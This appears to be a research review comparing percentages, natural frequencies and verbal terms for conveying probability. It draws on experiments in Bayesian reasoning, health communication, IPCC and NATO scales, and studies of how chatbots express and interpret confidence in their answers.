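Users deciding whether to trust an answer want to know how likely it is to be right, and a percentage gives them that probability directly. Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014), in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, tested whether it helps to give people figures in the same form as the question. They told 166 students about a device that flags dishonest insurance claims. Some students read counts, including that 150 of every 200 flagged claimants had filed a valid claim. Others read the same facts as probabilities, including a 75% chance that a flagged claimant had filed a valid claim. The question was either how many of 200 flagged claimants had filed fraudulent claims or how likely a flagged claimant was to have filed one. Once students had found the right figure among several, they needed one subtraction to get the answer,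 50 people or 25%.

When the question used the same format as the data, 37% of students were right with counts and 33% with probabilities, which is no real difference. When the formats differed, only 20% of those who read counts could give the probability, and only 10% of those who read probabilities could give the count. Students whose formats matched also took about a quarter less time. Counts thus lost their advantage when the problem took only one step, and understanding a chatbot's confidence in one answer takes even less work.

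In their last experiment, Ayal and Beyth-Marom gave 92 students mammogram results as counts based on 100 women, and then asked about a new group of women who had tested positive. Some students estimated how many of the group would have cancer, and others estimated the probability for one woman picked at random. When the new group also had 100 women, 61% of students got the number right and 50% got the probability right. When it had only 25 women, 35% got the number right and 56% got the probability right. The correct number falls from 8 to 2 in the smaller group, while the probability remains 8%. Ayal and Beyth-Marom conclude that probabilities have another, inherent advantage, because people can apply them to a new group without recalculating.

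The evidence for this is thin. Each group had only 20 to 27 students, and the difference between 35% and 56% was not statistically significant (p = 0.082, even on a test for a difference in only one direction). All the students read the data as counts, and only the question varied. The experiment therefore suggests that percentages are convenient for remembering a chance and applying it elsewhere, but it did not test how a screen should first display that chance.

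### Agreement between sender and receiver

Numbers have a clearer advantage over words than one numerical format has over another. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, compared words and numbers using a made-up intelligence report. Their 1,202 participants first saw a table of NATO's standard terms, in which "likely" means 60% to 90% and "unlikely" means 10% to 40%. Some participants who would read only words saw a version without the numbers. Everyone then read an analyst's forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, and estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. The forecast used a word, a range of percentages, or both.

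| Format of the forecast | Best estimate within the intended range | Best estimate of exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 40% | 23.3% |
| Word and range | 69% | 5.5% |
| Range alone | 69% | 2.6% |

With words alone, the typical estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", which means many readers missed even the direction of the forecast. Adding numbers helped greatly, but keeping the word alongside them added nothing. The word could even do harm, and Mandel and Irwin cite a study of a cancer drug by Peter Knapp and colleagues in which people overestimated the risk of side effects far more when they read "common" as well as "up to 1 in 10" than when they read the numbers alone.

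The comparison gave numbers some advantage, because readers of the ranges still had them on the screen when they gave their estimates, while readers of the words had to remember the table or click to see it again. Those who looked again agreed with the analyst more often, but still less often than readers who had the numbers in the forecast. Some participants were careless, whatever the format. About 19% gave a best estimate outside their own lowest and highest estimates, and nearly a third of those who had the range in front of them gave a best estimate outside it. The forecasts used ranges, so the experiment did not test a single percentage such as "80%".

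Readers also seem to like numbers. Of the 13 usable findings on this in the health reviews, eight showed readers preferring numbers, with or without words, to words alone, while two favoured words and three showed no difference. But the people who make forecasts often prefer words. Mandel and Irwin note one suggested reason, that a verbal forecast is harder to prove wrong.

### False precision, low numeracy and "50%"

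Critics of percentages object that "83%" implies more knowledge than a chatbot has. If its answers at 78% and 88% confidence are right equally often, users learn nothing from the difference between those figures. Rounding solves much of this problem. A developer can test how finely the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and round to the nearest five or ten points accordingly. Mandel and Irwin also recommend ranges, such as "70% to 90%", when a forecaster is unsure of the probability itself. But ranges give the reader more to take in, and there is weak evidence from the health reviews that people answer questions about a single figure more accurately. A vague word avoids implying precision but leaves the reader to guess the number.

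Percentages may also be too hard for people with low numeracy. In the NATO experiment, participants with higher numeracy agreed more closely with the intended meaning, though the correlations were modest (0.18 to 0.24, depending on the measure). Verbal reasoning predicted agreement almost as well. Mandel and Irwin take this as a sign that a list of defined words wouldn't solve the problem for people who struggle with numbers. But their correlations combine all the formats, so they don't show whether such people lose more from words or from percentages.

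The insurance experiment suggests that readers should not have to convert between formats. Among students with lower numeracy, 25% were right when the question and the data had the same format, but only 5% when they did not. Bonner and colleagues likewise advise writers to do the arithmetic for their readers. They also mention evidence that people find percentages below 1% harder than the equivalent frequencies. That matters little for a chatbot that is 80% sure, but a system that is wrong in 0.1% of cases may do better to say "1 in 1,000", or "10 in 10,000" to avoid the 1-in-X format.

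A further objection is that "50%" is ambiguous, because some people use it to mean an even chance and others to mean that they have no idea. Numbers greatly reduce this problem among readers, as the last column of the table shows. About 11% of those who read only words put their best estimate near 50% and gave almost no range around it, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these readers could not turn a word into a number.

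Percentages do not solve the problem when a chatbot gives its confidence as "50%". On a yes-or-no question, that is no better than a coin toss, but on a question with a hundred plausible answers, such as the year a bridge opened, it reflects a good deal of knowledge. A chatbot should therefore use "50%" only when it estimates an even chance of being right, and state plainly when it has no basis for an answer.

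### From patients and forecasts to chatbots

None of these experiments involved an AI system's confidence in its own answers. The Making Numbers Meaningful reviews covered only health research and excluded studies of professional audiences, so they offer little guidance on engineers or officials who oversee AI systems. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker warn that no format is best for every purpose, even within medicine. But numbers also outperformed words in the intelligence experiment, which suggests that their advantage does not depend on a medical setting.

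Some results should carry over to AI systems better than others. The 1-in-X effect comes mainly from studies of unwelcome events, so it is relevant to a model's chance of error. The effect of describing an outcome as a success or a failure is more widely relevant. In all 11 usable findings, people thought a good outcome was more likely when they read the chance that it would happen than when they read the chance that it would not. People will therefore probably be more confident in an answer described as "80% likely to be right" than in one described as "20% likely to be wrong", and using a fixed scale does not prevent this.

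The biggest difference is that a 10% risk of a side effect usually rests on a count of patients, while a chatbot may write "80%" without having counted anything. A supporter of percentages can reply that the model does not have to write the number itself. A developer can take a measure that Terranova and colleagues found better calibrated, such as token probabilities, convert it into a percentage, correct it against past results and display it next to the answer.

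## The case for words

A chatbot's answer often contains several claims, and the model may be surer of some than of others. One percentage beside the whole answer doesn't show which claims are doubtful, and a percentage after every claim would be tiresome to read. Words like "probably" and "may" can mark the doubtful claims within a sentence, as in "The bridge opened in 1932, probably in the spring, and may have been the first of its kind in the region." People already use such words to tell each other how sure they are, so readers don't have to learn anything new.

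### Why people choose words

Children learn words for uncertainty before they learn percentages. Juanchich and Sirota, in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, cite estimates that English speakers learn "maybe" at about four and a half and "likely" at about six, but "percent" at eight and "percentage" at ten. To see which format people choose unprompted, they had interviewers ask 55 adults for help with a quiz. Some questions were about facts, such as whether the Luster is a Norwegian fish. Others were about what a person would do, such as giving blood when a neighbour asked, or about chance, such as rolling an even number with a die. People used words in 83% of their answers about facts and 75% of those about other people's choices, but in only 36% of those about dice and cards. When about 200 people answered the same questions in writing, the figures were 70%, 66% and 30%.

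A chatbot that is unsure when a bridge opened is like the people asked about the fish, because its doubt comes from missing knowledge. But in a third experiment, a pie chart gave 220 people an exact probability for each event, and the use of words fell to about 42%, whatever the question was about. People seem to choose words largely because they have only a rough idea of the probability. That is a good reason for a model to use words when nobody has a reliable estimate of its chance of being right, but a weaker one when its developer has measured that chance.

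When an estimate is rough, a vague word such as "probably" can be more honest than a number because it doesn't imply that the estimate is precise or well founded. Ulmer and colleagues point out that listeners treat round numbers such as 50 as approximate but expect precision from a number such as 52. They add that users may think a chatbot's percentage has a firmer basis than it does.

Words can also convey more than a probability. Even if both stand for 20%, "a small chance" draws attention to the possibility that something will happen, and "unlikely" to the possibility that it won't. Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, call this property directionality. It lets listeners infer what the speaker expected earlier, since someone who calls a 20% chance "a slight hope" has probably been hoping for more. Words can also give the reason for a doubt. A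 user can learn what to check from "the two sources I found disagree about the date", but not from "60% sure". Ulmer's group want models to explain their doubts like this, though they admit that researchers still struggle to explain why a model gives the answers it does.

Words are also practical. Tao, Yeh and colleagues note in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) that companies often hide their models' token probabilities and that sampling many answers to one question takes a lot of computation. Hedging words come with the answer and require almost no extra computation.

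### Learning from human doubt

Ulmer's group build these points into a general principle called anthropomimetic uncertainty, which means expressing uncertainty partly as people do. They argue that listeners protect themselves from false information by considering whether the speaker is reliable and whether the claim is plausible. Both checks work badly with a chatbot, because its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones and people often ask about subjects they know too little about to notice a mistake. In a test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in March 2025, ChatGPT gave wrong answers 67% of the time when asked to identify news articles, but it hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

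People tend to treat anything that converses with them as a human speaker, so they will take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge, whether or not the developer intended it. Since designers probably can't prevent this, Ulmer and colleagues conclude that models should hedge the way people expect a careful speaker to. They do not want models to seem more human in other ways.

People differ in what they mean by "probably", but each person tends to use the word for much the same level of confidence. Ulmer's group found that the six models it tested, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were not this consistent. The group gave them the same 250 trivia questions in different imaginary settings, such as an employee answering a boss or a suspect answering an interrogator, and their calibration varied drastically between settings. Most of the models expressed uncertainty in almost every answer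 when playing a citizen addressing a monarch. These models are now old, but the experiment shows why models have to be selective in imitating people. People hedge to be polite, to defer to someone of higher status or to avoid blame, and a model that copied those habits would make its hedges less informative.

The proposal also responds to a bias in research. In the 53 publications on stated confidence that Ulmer's group surveyed, 61% of the methods used numbers, and only 19% worked hedges naturally into the answer. Numbers are easier for researchers to extract and score, but that is little evidence of what helps users. Ulmer's group suggest using words where precision isn't essential. They don't claim that words are always better, and they leave open when a model should switch to numbers.

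### How differently people read the same word

The main objection to words is that readers may not understand them as the writer intended. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies of how the public understands English words for probability. In 24 of them, people translated the words into numbers. The table gives the results for six common words.

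| Word | Average across studies | Lowest and highest study averages | Lowest and highest individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7% to 21% | 0% to 80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13% to 27% | 0% to 85% |
| Possible | 43% | 37% to 62% | not reported |
| Probable | 70% | 66% to 74% | 20% to 100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66% to 94% | not reported |
| Very likely | 84% | 75% to 93% | 20% to 100% |

The last column makes the disagreement look worse than it usually is. It comes from only four studies and shows the most extreme answer anyone gave, including any from people who misunderstood the task. The averages are in a sensible order, and those for "probable" hardly differ between studies. A writer can therefore expect a large audience to understand "probable" as about 70% on average, but a single chatbot user may take it to mean 55% or 90%.

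Each reader also interprets these words broadly. According to Dhami and Mandel, some physicians thought "possible" could span 63 percentage points. People disagree more about negative words such as "unlikely" than about positive ones such as "likely".

The meaning of a word also depends on context. Ulmer's group cite evidence that people take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common. The direction of any effect of severity is uncertain, so a designer can't correct for it. In one study that Ulmer's group cite, "possible" suggested a higher chance when it described deafness than when it described insomnia. But Andreadis and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction, with "rare" averaging 10% for severe events and 14% for mild ones.

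People also don't notice when they have misunderstood each other. Dhami and Mandel report that whether people think they have communicated a probability successfully is unrelated to whether they have. A user who wrongly takes "likely" to mean 90% has no reason to ask what the chatbot meant.

Probabilities given as words are also hard to combine. People average and multiply them less accurately than numerical ones, and guess more often. When two forecasters give numbers, people tend to average them, but when both say "likely", people tend to add the forecasts together and reach a more extreme estimate. That can be reasonable if the forecasters have independent evidence, but if a user asks two chatbots trained on much the same text, the second "likely" adds little information.

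Dhami and Mandel find that people who struggle with numbers also have more trouble than others with words, though some writers choose words to help them. These people distinguish less clearly between the meanings of different terms, and their interpretations vary more with the subject.

### The preference paradox

People often prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers, a pattern psychologists call the preference paradox. In a 1993 study by Thomas Wallsten and colleagues, 45% of participants said they usually preferred words when giving opinions, while 70% preferred numbers when receiving them. In 10 of the health review's 12 samples, most people also wanted to receive numbers, either alone or with words.

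Not every study has found the same preferences. In one group of patients that Juanchich and Sirota describe, 35% wanted words, 32% wanted numbers and 22% had no preference. They also describe three studies in which people expressing their own uncertainty could choose between a vague word, such as "possible", and a vague number, such as "30% to 40%". On average, most chose the number. So speakers may seem to prefer words partly because they want to be vague, which they can also do with a range of numbers.

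For AI systems, the paradox is an argument for numbers. Much of the case for words is that they are easy and natural for the speaker, but a chatbot can write "70%" as easily as "probably". Only the reader's preference matters, then, and readers usually prefer numbers.

A company might still want its chatbot to use vague words so that the chatbot is harder to blame for mistakes. The evidence that people hedge for this reason is mixed. In one experiment, basketball experts did not use words more often when their listeners had money at stake. Vague words also don't reliably protect the speaker from blame. Dhami and Mandel cite experiments in which forecasters who had called an event "unlikely" lost more credibility when it happened than those who had given it a 20% chance.

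### Fixed scales

Several organizations have tried to keep words but remove their ambiguity by publishing a list of terms and the range of probabilities each one stands for. The European Commission's scale for medicine leaflets defines a "common" side effect as one that affects 1% to 10% of patients and a "rare" one as affecting 0.01% to 0.1%. Andreadis and colleagues found that readers put "common" at about 59% on average and "rare" at about 10%, which is at least a hundred times the intended figure for "rare". In two studies with a total of 1,053 participants, an average of 70% gave a number outside the official range. A patient who takes the words in their everyday sense could refuse a fairly safe drug.

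The best-tested scale comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. It defines "very likely" as more than 90% and "unlikely" as less than 33%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so people underestimated how sure the scientists were.

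Some participants had the IPCC's table of definitions, while others saw the numerical range in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Putting the range in the sentence brought estimates closer to the official meaning and made readers of different languages agree more. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that this format doubled the rate of correct interpretations for the most extreme words.

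Many readers still missed the intended range when numbers accompanied the words. Dhami and Mandel report that adding numbers in brackets raised agreement with the IPCC scale from 28% to 54%. Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting on the survey for the news site SciDev.Net, put agreement at about 40% with the numbers displayed. Budescu told them that some participants might have mixed in their own opinions about the climate, despite instructions not to. Chatbot users could likewise interpret a stated probability as lower when they already doubt the answer.

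Another approach is to change the definitions to fit the readers. Budescu and three colleagues, including Dhami and Mandel, asked Americans what the four terms in the survey meant to them in daily life, and set new ranges to match. About 40% of estimates from Australian and British participants fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The IPCC's range for "very likely" was too narrow and too close to certainty, which fits the average of 84% in the health studies. But Dhami and Mandel, who worked on the new scale, conclude that organizations have had little success in standardizing what words mean.

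Intelligence agencies have had similar trouble. Dhami and Mandel report that security professionals, like the public, underestimate the high terms on official probability scales and overestimate the low ones. Analysts don't always use the terms as instructed either. When researchers let readers open a table or hover over a word to see its range, only about half did.

### What models mean by "likely"

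With a chatbot, the meaning of "likely" depends on how the model has learned to use the word. Mayank Kejriwal and two colleagues at the University of Southern California compared how people and models interpret such phrases in a study published in *npj Complexity*. According to Ballon's report for the university, *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, they tested 17 phrases on models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, several LLaMA models and the Chinese model ERNIE-4.0. The models assigned probabilities to the phrases in dozens of scenarios, some in Chinese. For 13 of the 17 phrases, their numbers differed significantly from people's.

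Models and people mostly agreed on the meaning of extreme phrases such as "almost certain", but not on those in the middle. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance while a human reader assumes about 65%. More capable models weren't necessarily closer to people, since GPT-3.5 matched people better than GPT-4 did in several cases. Changing the prompt from English to Chinese also often shifted the models' estimates.

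If a model's "likely" answers are right 80% of the time but users expect 65%, they will be too cautious and check more answers than they need to. The same mismatch can make people overconfident when a model summarizes what a person has written. A doctor who writes that a treatment is "likely" to work, meaning 65%, may get back a summary written as if the chance were 80%.

Newer models seem closer to people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number on each of 11 expressions, ten times each. It compared their answers with averages that Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz compiled from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but their numbers were usually somewhat higher. The biggest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people. The paper also found weak evidence that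 the models inflated the numbers for negative words such as "unlikely" more than for positive ones. The models may not be the only reason for the closer match, because the paper gave them each word on its own, whereas Kejriwal's team put the words in scenarios.

Context does affect how models interpret expressions of uncertainty. The same paper cites work by Catarina Belem and colleagues, who asked models how sure a speaker was of a statement. The models gave the same phrase a higher probability when they rated the statement as true. People did this too, but much less. A model summarizing an expert's cautious report could therefore make the expert sound surer than she was of claims the model rates as true.

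These studies mostly asked models to turn words into numbers, but a chatbot that expresses doubt has to do the reverse. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested both directions by giving each model a number, asking for a matching word, and later asking what number that word stood for. Most models gave a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance.

A model may define "very likely" as people do but still use it for answers that are often wrong. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings for 115 expressions. For each model, they then gave each expression the score that best predicted whether answers containing it were right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, "very likely" scored 0.36, compared with 0.85 in the human ratings, and "almost certain" scored 0.68, compared with 0.92.

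These scores show how well GPT-4o's use of each word matched its success on one set of questions, not what it takes the words to mean. Some are clearly unreliable. "Likely" scored zero, for example, which would mean that any answer containing it was wrong. The method used only 300 training questions from each dataset, so a few answers could have decided the score of a rare word. But the problem was not limited to rare words. When Duan's group used the human ratings to separate GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones on school mathematics problems, the AUC was 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Scores fitted to the model raised it to about 0.6. The human ratings did better than chance on most of the other combinations of model and dataset, so the models' hedges did carry some information.

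Developers have to measure how often a model's "very likely" answers are right, just as they do with percentages. A list of definitions can't replace that measurement, because it only defines what "very likely" should mean.

### Can words be made more reliable?

One remedy is to give a number as well as a word, which helps readers more than a word alone. Many people like the combination, and between 18% and 54% chose it in the six health samples that offered it. But most of the benefit seems to come from the number, since adding the word made no difference in Mandel and Irwin's NATO experiment. The order can also matter. In a study cited by Dhami and Mandel, forecasters who turned out to be wrong lost more credibility if they had written "unlikely, 20%" than if they had put the number first. A better use for the words is to give the reason for the doubt, such as "I'm about 60% sure, because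 the two sources I found disagree."

A published scale is more promising for chatbots than for human authors because software can apply the same table every time. Some IPCC authors have admitted choosing terms to suit policymakers who wanted findings they could act on. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, matched a model's measured confidence to hedging phrases, using a published analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions. This makes the model's choice of words consistent and close to the average reader's interpretation. It doesn't help readers who interpret the words very differently, and the IPCC studies suggest that there are many.

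Ulmer and colleagues propose adapting the wording to each user, based on what the person already knows and how they have acted on earlier answers. In a simple version, the system would ask a new user what percentage they associate with each of ten words, then choose its words accordingly. This is plausible because what each person means by these words is fairly stable, but Ulmer's group report no test of it, and the effects of context would limit its accuracy. It would also cause trouble when people share an answer. If one colleague takes "likely" to mean 60% and another 85%, an answer worded for the first will mislead the second. Ballon quotes Kejriwal as saying that when a user's own words are vague, the system should ask what the user means, or at least show how it is interpreting the word.

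## How large the natural-frequency advantage is and what causes it

In the experiments by Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and their colleagues, close to half of the participants correctly interpreted a test result when given natural frequencies. The average across the wider literature is much lower. In 2017, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of two decades of such experiments. About 4% of people solved the standard problem when it gave probabilities, and about 24% when it gave natural frequencies.

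The advantage can look large or small depending on how those figures are compared. Natural frequencies produced six times as many right answers and multiplied the odds of a right answer by about seven, roughly twice the improvement that the Cochrane review's figure implies. But the gain was only 20 percentage points, and three quarters of people given natural frequencies still got the answer wrong.

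### When the advantage shrinks

*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), which reported an earlier stage of the work with 90 comparisons from 30 papers, listed several conditions that reduced the advantage. It was smaller when problems gave only two figures, which leaves less to calculate in either format, and when both versions came with a diagram.

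Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, quote the finished meta-analysis's figures for diagrams. The share of right answers was 4% without a diagram and 26% with one for probabilities, and 24% and 47% for natural frequencies. On average, adding a diagram to probabilities helped about as much as replacing them with natural frequencies. The gap between the formats was about 20 points with or without diagrams, but with diagrams the odds of a right answer were only two and a half times as high for natural frequencies as for probabilities.

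More surprisingly, McDowell and Jacobs also found a smaller advantage when natural-frequency problems asked for a frequency as the answer. Cosmides and Tooby, and later Ayal and Beyth-Marom, had found that natural frequencies lose much of their benefit when the question asks for the answer in a different format. Few experiments have compared matched and mismatched questions directly, so those that did are better evidence on this point than an average over the whole literature.

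Results also vary greatly between groups of people. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, 39% of answers were right with natural frequencies and 20% with percentages. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) cites more extreme results. Almost 90% of highly numerate students solved a short problem about red and green apples. But natural frequencies did not help pregnant women, their companions or midwives interpret a screening test for Down syndrome, and none of the midwives got the answer right.

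### Turning counts back into probabilities

Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) examined the written calculations of 180 students at the University of Regensburg to find out why so many people fail Bayesian problems even when given natural frequencies (*Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*). Most of the students were training to teach mathematics. Each solved one problem in probabilities and another in natural frequencies.

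One of the problems was about heroin addiction. Of 100,000 people, 10 are addicted. All 10 have fresh needle marks, and so do 190 of the other 99,990, so 10 of the 200 people with fresh needle marks (5%) are addicted. In the natural-frequency version, students had to give a proportion, which they could write in either format.

Across both problems, 49% of the students who received counts converted them into probabilities. Only 9% of them succeeded, compared with 61% of those who kept the counts. Of the students who received probabilities, just 18% converted them into counts. Of these, 53% succeeded, compared with 13% of those who kept the probabilities.

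Although the students chose their own method, mathematical ability doesn't seem to explain who used counts. The 42 students on the most mathematical teaching course got 50% of their answers right, compared with 21% for everyone else, yet they used counts no more often. Weber and colleagues suspect that habit kept students from using counts. German schools mostly teach students to calculate with probabilities, and a familiar method can stop people from noticing a simpler one, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Some students may also have thought that counts weren't proper mathematics.

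The other problem, about drunk drivers, showed almost no natural-frequency advantage: 22% of answers were correct with natural frequencies and 19% with probabilities. Weber and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the question, which was harder to read than the one about heroin.

### How much the wording matters

Sirota's group tested the effect of wording directly, in seven experiments with 4,909 adults in the United Kingdom. They reworded medical problems from earlier research without changing the numbers. In one problem, 15 of every 10,000 pregnant women are carrying a child with Down syndrome, and the reader has to work out what a positive screening test means. The table paraphrases the two versions.

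| Part of the problem | Standard wording | Improved wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | If the child has Down syndrome, the test may still miss it. Of every 15 such women, 12 test positive. | 12 women test positive, out of the 15 whose child has Down syndrome. |
| False alarms | If the child does not have it, the test may still be positive. Of every 9,985 such women, 799 test positive. | Besides those 12, another 799 women test positive, out of the remaining 9,985 whose child does not have it. |
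| Question | In a new group of women who tested positive, how many have a child with Down syndrome? | In that new group, how many women have a child with Down syndrome, out of all who tested positive? |

The improved wording puts each number next to the group it describes, and "besides those 12" is a cue to add the two numbers. The answer is 12 in 811, or 1.5%. Three of the experiments compared both wordings with single-event probabilities.

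| Problem | Probabilities | Counts, standard wording | Counts, improved wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test for diabetes | 3.4% right | 1.0% right | 11.2% right |
| The same test, with two further changes to the improved version | 2.7% right | 1.5% right | 12.3% right |
| Test for an unnamed genetic illness | 0.5% right | 4.0% right | 13.4% right |

Counts were not significantly better than probabilities in any of the three with standard wording, but they were better in all three with improved wording. Over all seven experiments, the improved wording raised the share of right answers to problems stated in counts by an average of 14.6 percentage points.

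This comparison is unfair to probabilities, which kept their old wording, so another of the experiments gave percentages the improved wording too. Only 4.3% of people solved that version, compared with 22.7% for counts with the same wording. Readers of the percentages had to work out 80% of 10% and 20% of 90%, which are 8% and 18%, and then divide 8 by 26. Although the numbers were easy, clear wording did not make up for the extra steps. Counts therefore do have an advantage of their own, at least once people can follow the text.

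Most people can do the arithmetic that natural frequencies require. In a further experiment, only 10% of 849 people solved the Down syndrome problem, but 87% could fill in the answer when the question was "12 out of (12 + 799)". The hard part is finding the right numbers to combine. Johnson and Tubau, in *Structural mapping in statistical word problems*, explain this as a failure to move a number from one group to another. The text introduces the 12 women as part of the 15 whose child has Down syndrome, but to answer the question, readers must count them as part of the 811 who test positive. Many readers keep them in the first group and answer "12 out of 15".

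Other changes to the text have had mixed results. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment by Alvitta Ottley and co-authors in which rephrasing alone raised the share of right answers from about 5% to over 40%. In another, by Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum, explaining that harmless cysts can cause a positive mammogram raised the share from 16% to 42%. A similar explanation made no clear difference when Sirota's group added it to the diabetes problem.

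The very low scores in these seven experiments don't overturn the meta-analysis. Participants were ordinary adults, typically earning well under a pound for a few minutes' work, and medical problems are harder than most. Sirota and colleagues accept that natural frequencies help in general. They contrast their own standard wording with that of a problem sixth-graders have solved well, in which 8 of the 10 people who lie have a red nose, as do 9 of the 90 who don't lie. Earlier experiments often changed the wording along with the format, so clearer sentences may explain some of the advantage they reported.

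### Two explanations

Since the 1990s, psychologists have mainly debated two explanations for the advantage. According to the ecological account, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage support, human minds are adapted to the counts people gather from experience. Cosmides and Tooby proposed a stronger version, in which evolution produced a specialized mental mechanism that works on counts but not on the probability of a single event.

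Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence concerns a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false alarm rate of 5%. In an earlier study, only 18% of doctors correctly answered that someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill, while 45% answered 95%. When Cosmides and Tooby put the problem in counts, 72% of their participants solved it. However, they also told participants that the test detects everyone who is ill, which the original problem left out, as the two texts quoted by Johnson and Tubau show.

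According to the nested-sets account, which goes back to a suggestion by Tversky and Kahneman in 1983, counts help because they show which group lies inside which. The people who are ill and test positive are a group inside everyone who tests positive. The chance that someone who tests positive is ill is the size of the inner group divided by the size of the outer one. On this view, any other format that makes the groups easy to see could also help, including probabilities.

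Supporters of the two accounts agree that normalized frequencies, which leave out the base rate, help little even though they are counts. They also agree that natural frequencies make the groups clearer and the arithmetic shorter, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage say their 1995 paper had already made both points. The two sides disagree only about whether counts have a further advantage because of how the mind evolved.

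If the ecological account is right, counts should work better than other numbers arranged in the same way, and pictures of separate people should work better than abstract diagrams. If the nested-sets account is right, neither the counts nor the pictures should matter as long as the groups are clear. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer write in *Ecological rationality or nested sets* that the ecological account also implies that people process natural frequencies automatically, while the nested-sets account implies deliberate analysis.

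### Chances instead of people

Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez tried to separate counts from nesting by writing problems about one person's "chances". In the earlier disease example, a person would have 10 chances in 1,000 of being ill, and the test would be positive in 8 of those 10 chances and in 95 of the other 990. These problems don't mention a group of patients, but the chances are nested in the same way that patients would be. They helped people about as much as natural frequencies did.

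Hoffrage, Gigerenzer and two co-authors replied in 2002 that such chances are really natural frequencies, since a reader can treat 1,000 chances as 1,000 similar people. Gary Brase, another supporter of the ecological account, later found that people did better on ambiguously worded problems when they interpreted the numbers as frequencies. This partly supports the reply, although people who chose this interpretation may already have understood the problem better. The reply also makes the ecological account harder to test, because if any nested whole numbers count as natural frequencies, the two accounts predict the same result.

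In a 2015 training study, Sirota and two co-authors taught some students with problems about chances and others with problems about frequencies. Between 64% and 74% solved problems correctly afterwards, and the results were about five times as likely if the two kinds of training were equally good as if they were not. But both groups also worked with diagrams, which may have taught them more than the words did.

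The question can also draw attention to the groups. Girotto and Gonzalez found that people did better when the question asked for both parts of the answer, the number of people who test positive and how many of those are ill. This helped even when the information was given as probabilities, which supports the nested-sets account.

Percentages are a harder test for that account. In 2000 Laura Macchi reported that natural frequencies had no advantage over percentages once the text made the groups equally clear. But her percentage problems gave the base rate as a count, such as 10 out of 100, which may have prompted people to convert the rest to counts, and she tested small groups of participants. The larger 2024 experiment, with about 170 people per version, found the gap between 4.3% and 22.7%. Making the groups clear is not enough if the reader still has to multiply.

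People can do better with percentages than with natural frequencies when the percentages require fewer steps. Stegmüller and colleagues asked people for the share of a population that both has a disease and tests positive. Fenwick's group reports that people were more accurate with probabilities than with natural frequencies in three of five ways of displaying the data, because those displays already showed the answer as a probability. With counts, people had to find two numbers and combine them. We would expect this result if people find the format that takes less work easier, but not if their minds are adapted to counts.

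### Diagrams

The averages from the meta-analysis suggest that a diagram can largely make up for using probabilities, but in two individual experiments it did not. In *Effects of visualizing statistical information*, tree diagrams and two-by-two tables raised the share of correct answers from 26% to 51% for natural frequencies, but only from 2% to 6% for probabilities. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, a tree diagram raised it from 6% to 22% for probabilities, still well below natural frequencies in plain text (42%) or in a tree (60%). People who solved the problem typically took about three minutes with the natural-frequency tree and about ten with probabilities in plain text.

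Advanced medical students did far better in a study by Kunzelmann and colleagues, where diagrams showed every relevant figure and students only had to find the right one. They solved 70% to 73% of the problems given in probabilities and 80% of those given in natural frequencies. The format made much less difference once the diagrams had removed the need to calculate.

Supporters of the ecological account expect pictures of separate people or objects to work best, because they resemble the cases people meet in life. In two experiments, Sirota and co-authors made the symbols in a diagram more or less realistic without changing its layout, and found no clear benefit from realism. Diagrams helped only when they clarified groups that the text had left obscure, as the nested-sets account predicts. Gigerenzer and colleagues, however, found that most fourth-graders could work out exact answers to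 problems when rows of symbols displayed natural frequencies, and so could most of the children with dyscalculia, a learning disorder that affects arithmetic. This shows how little mathematics natural frequencies require, but the symbols also made the groups visible, so either account can explain the result.

### Who benefits

Gretchen Chapman and Jingjing Liu gave a questionnaire to 342 college students and found the usual advantage for natural frequencies, but mainly among students with high numeracy (skill with numbers and proportions). They concluded that people need a certain level of numeracy before natural frequencies can help them much, which would mean that the format is less useful to the people who most need help.

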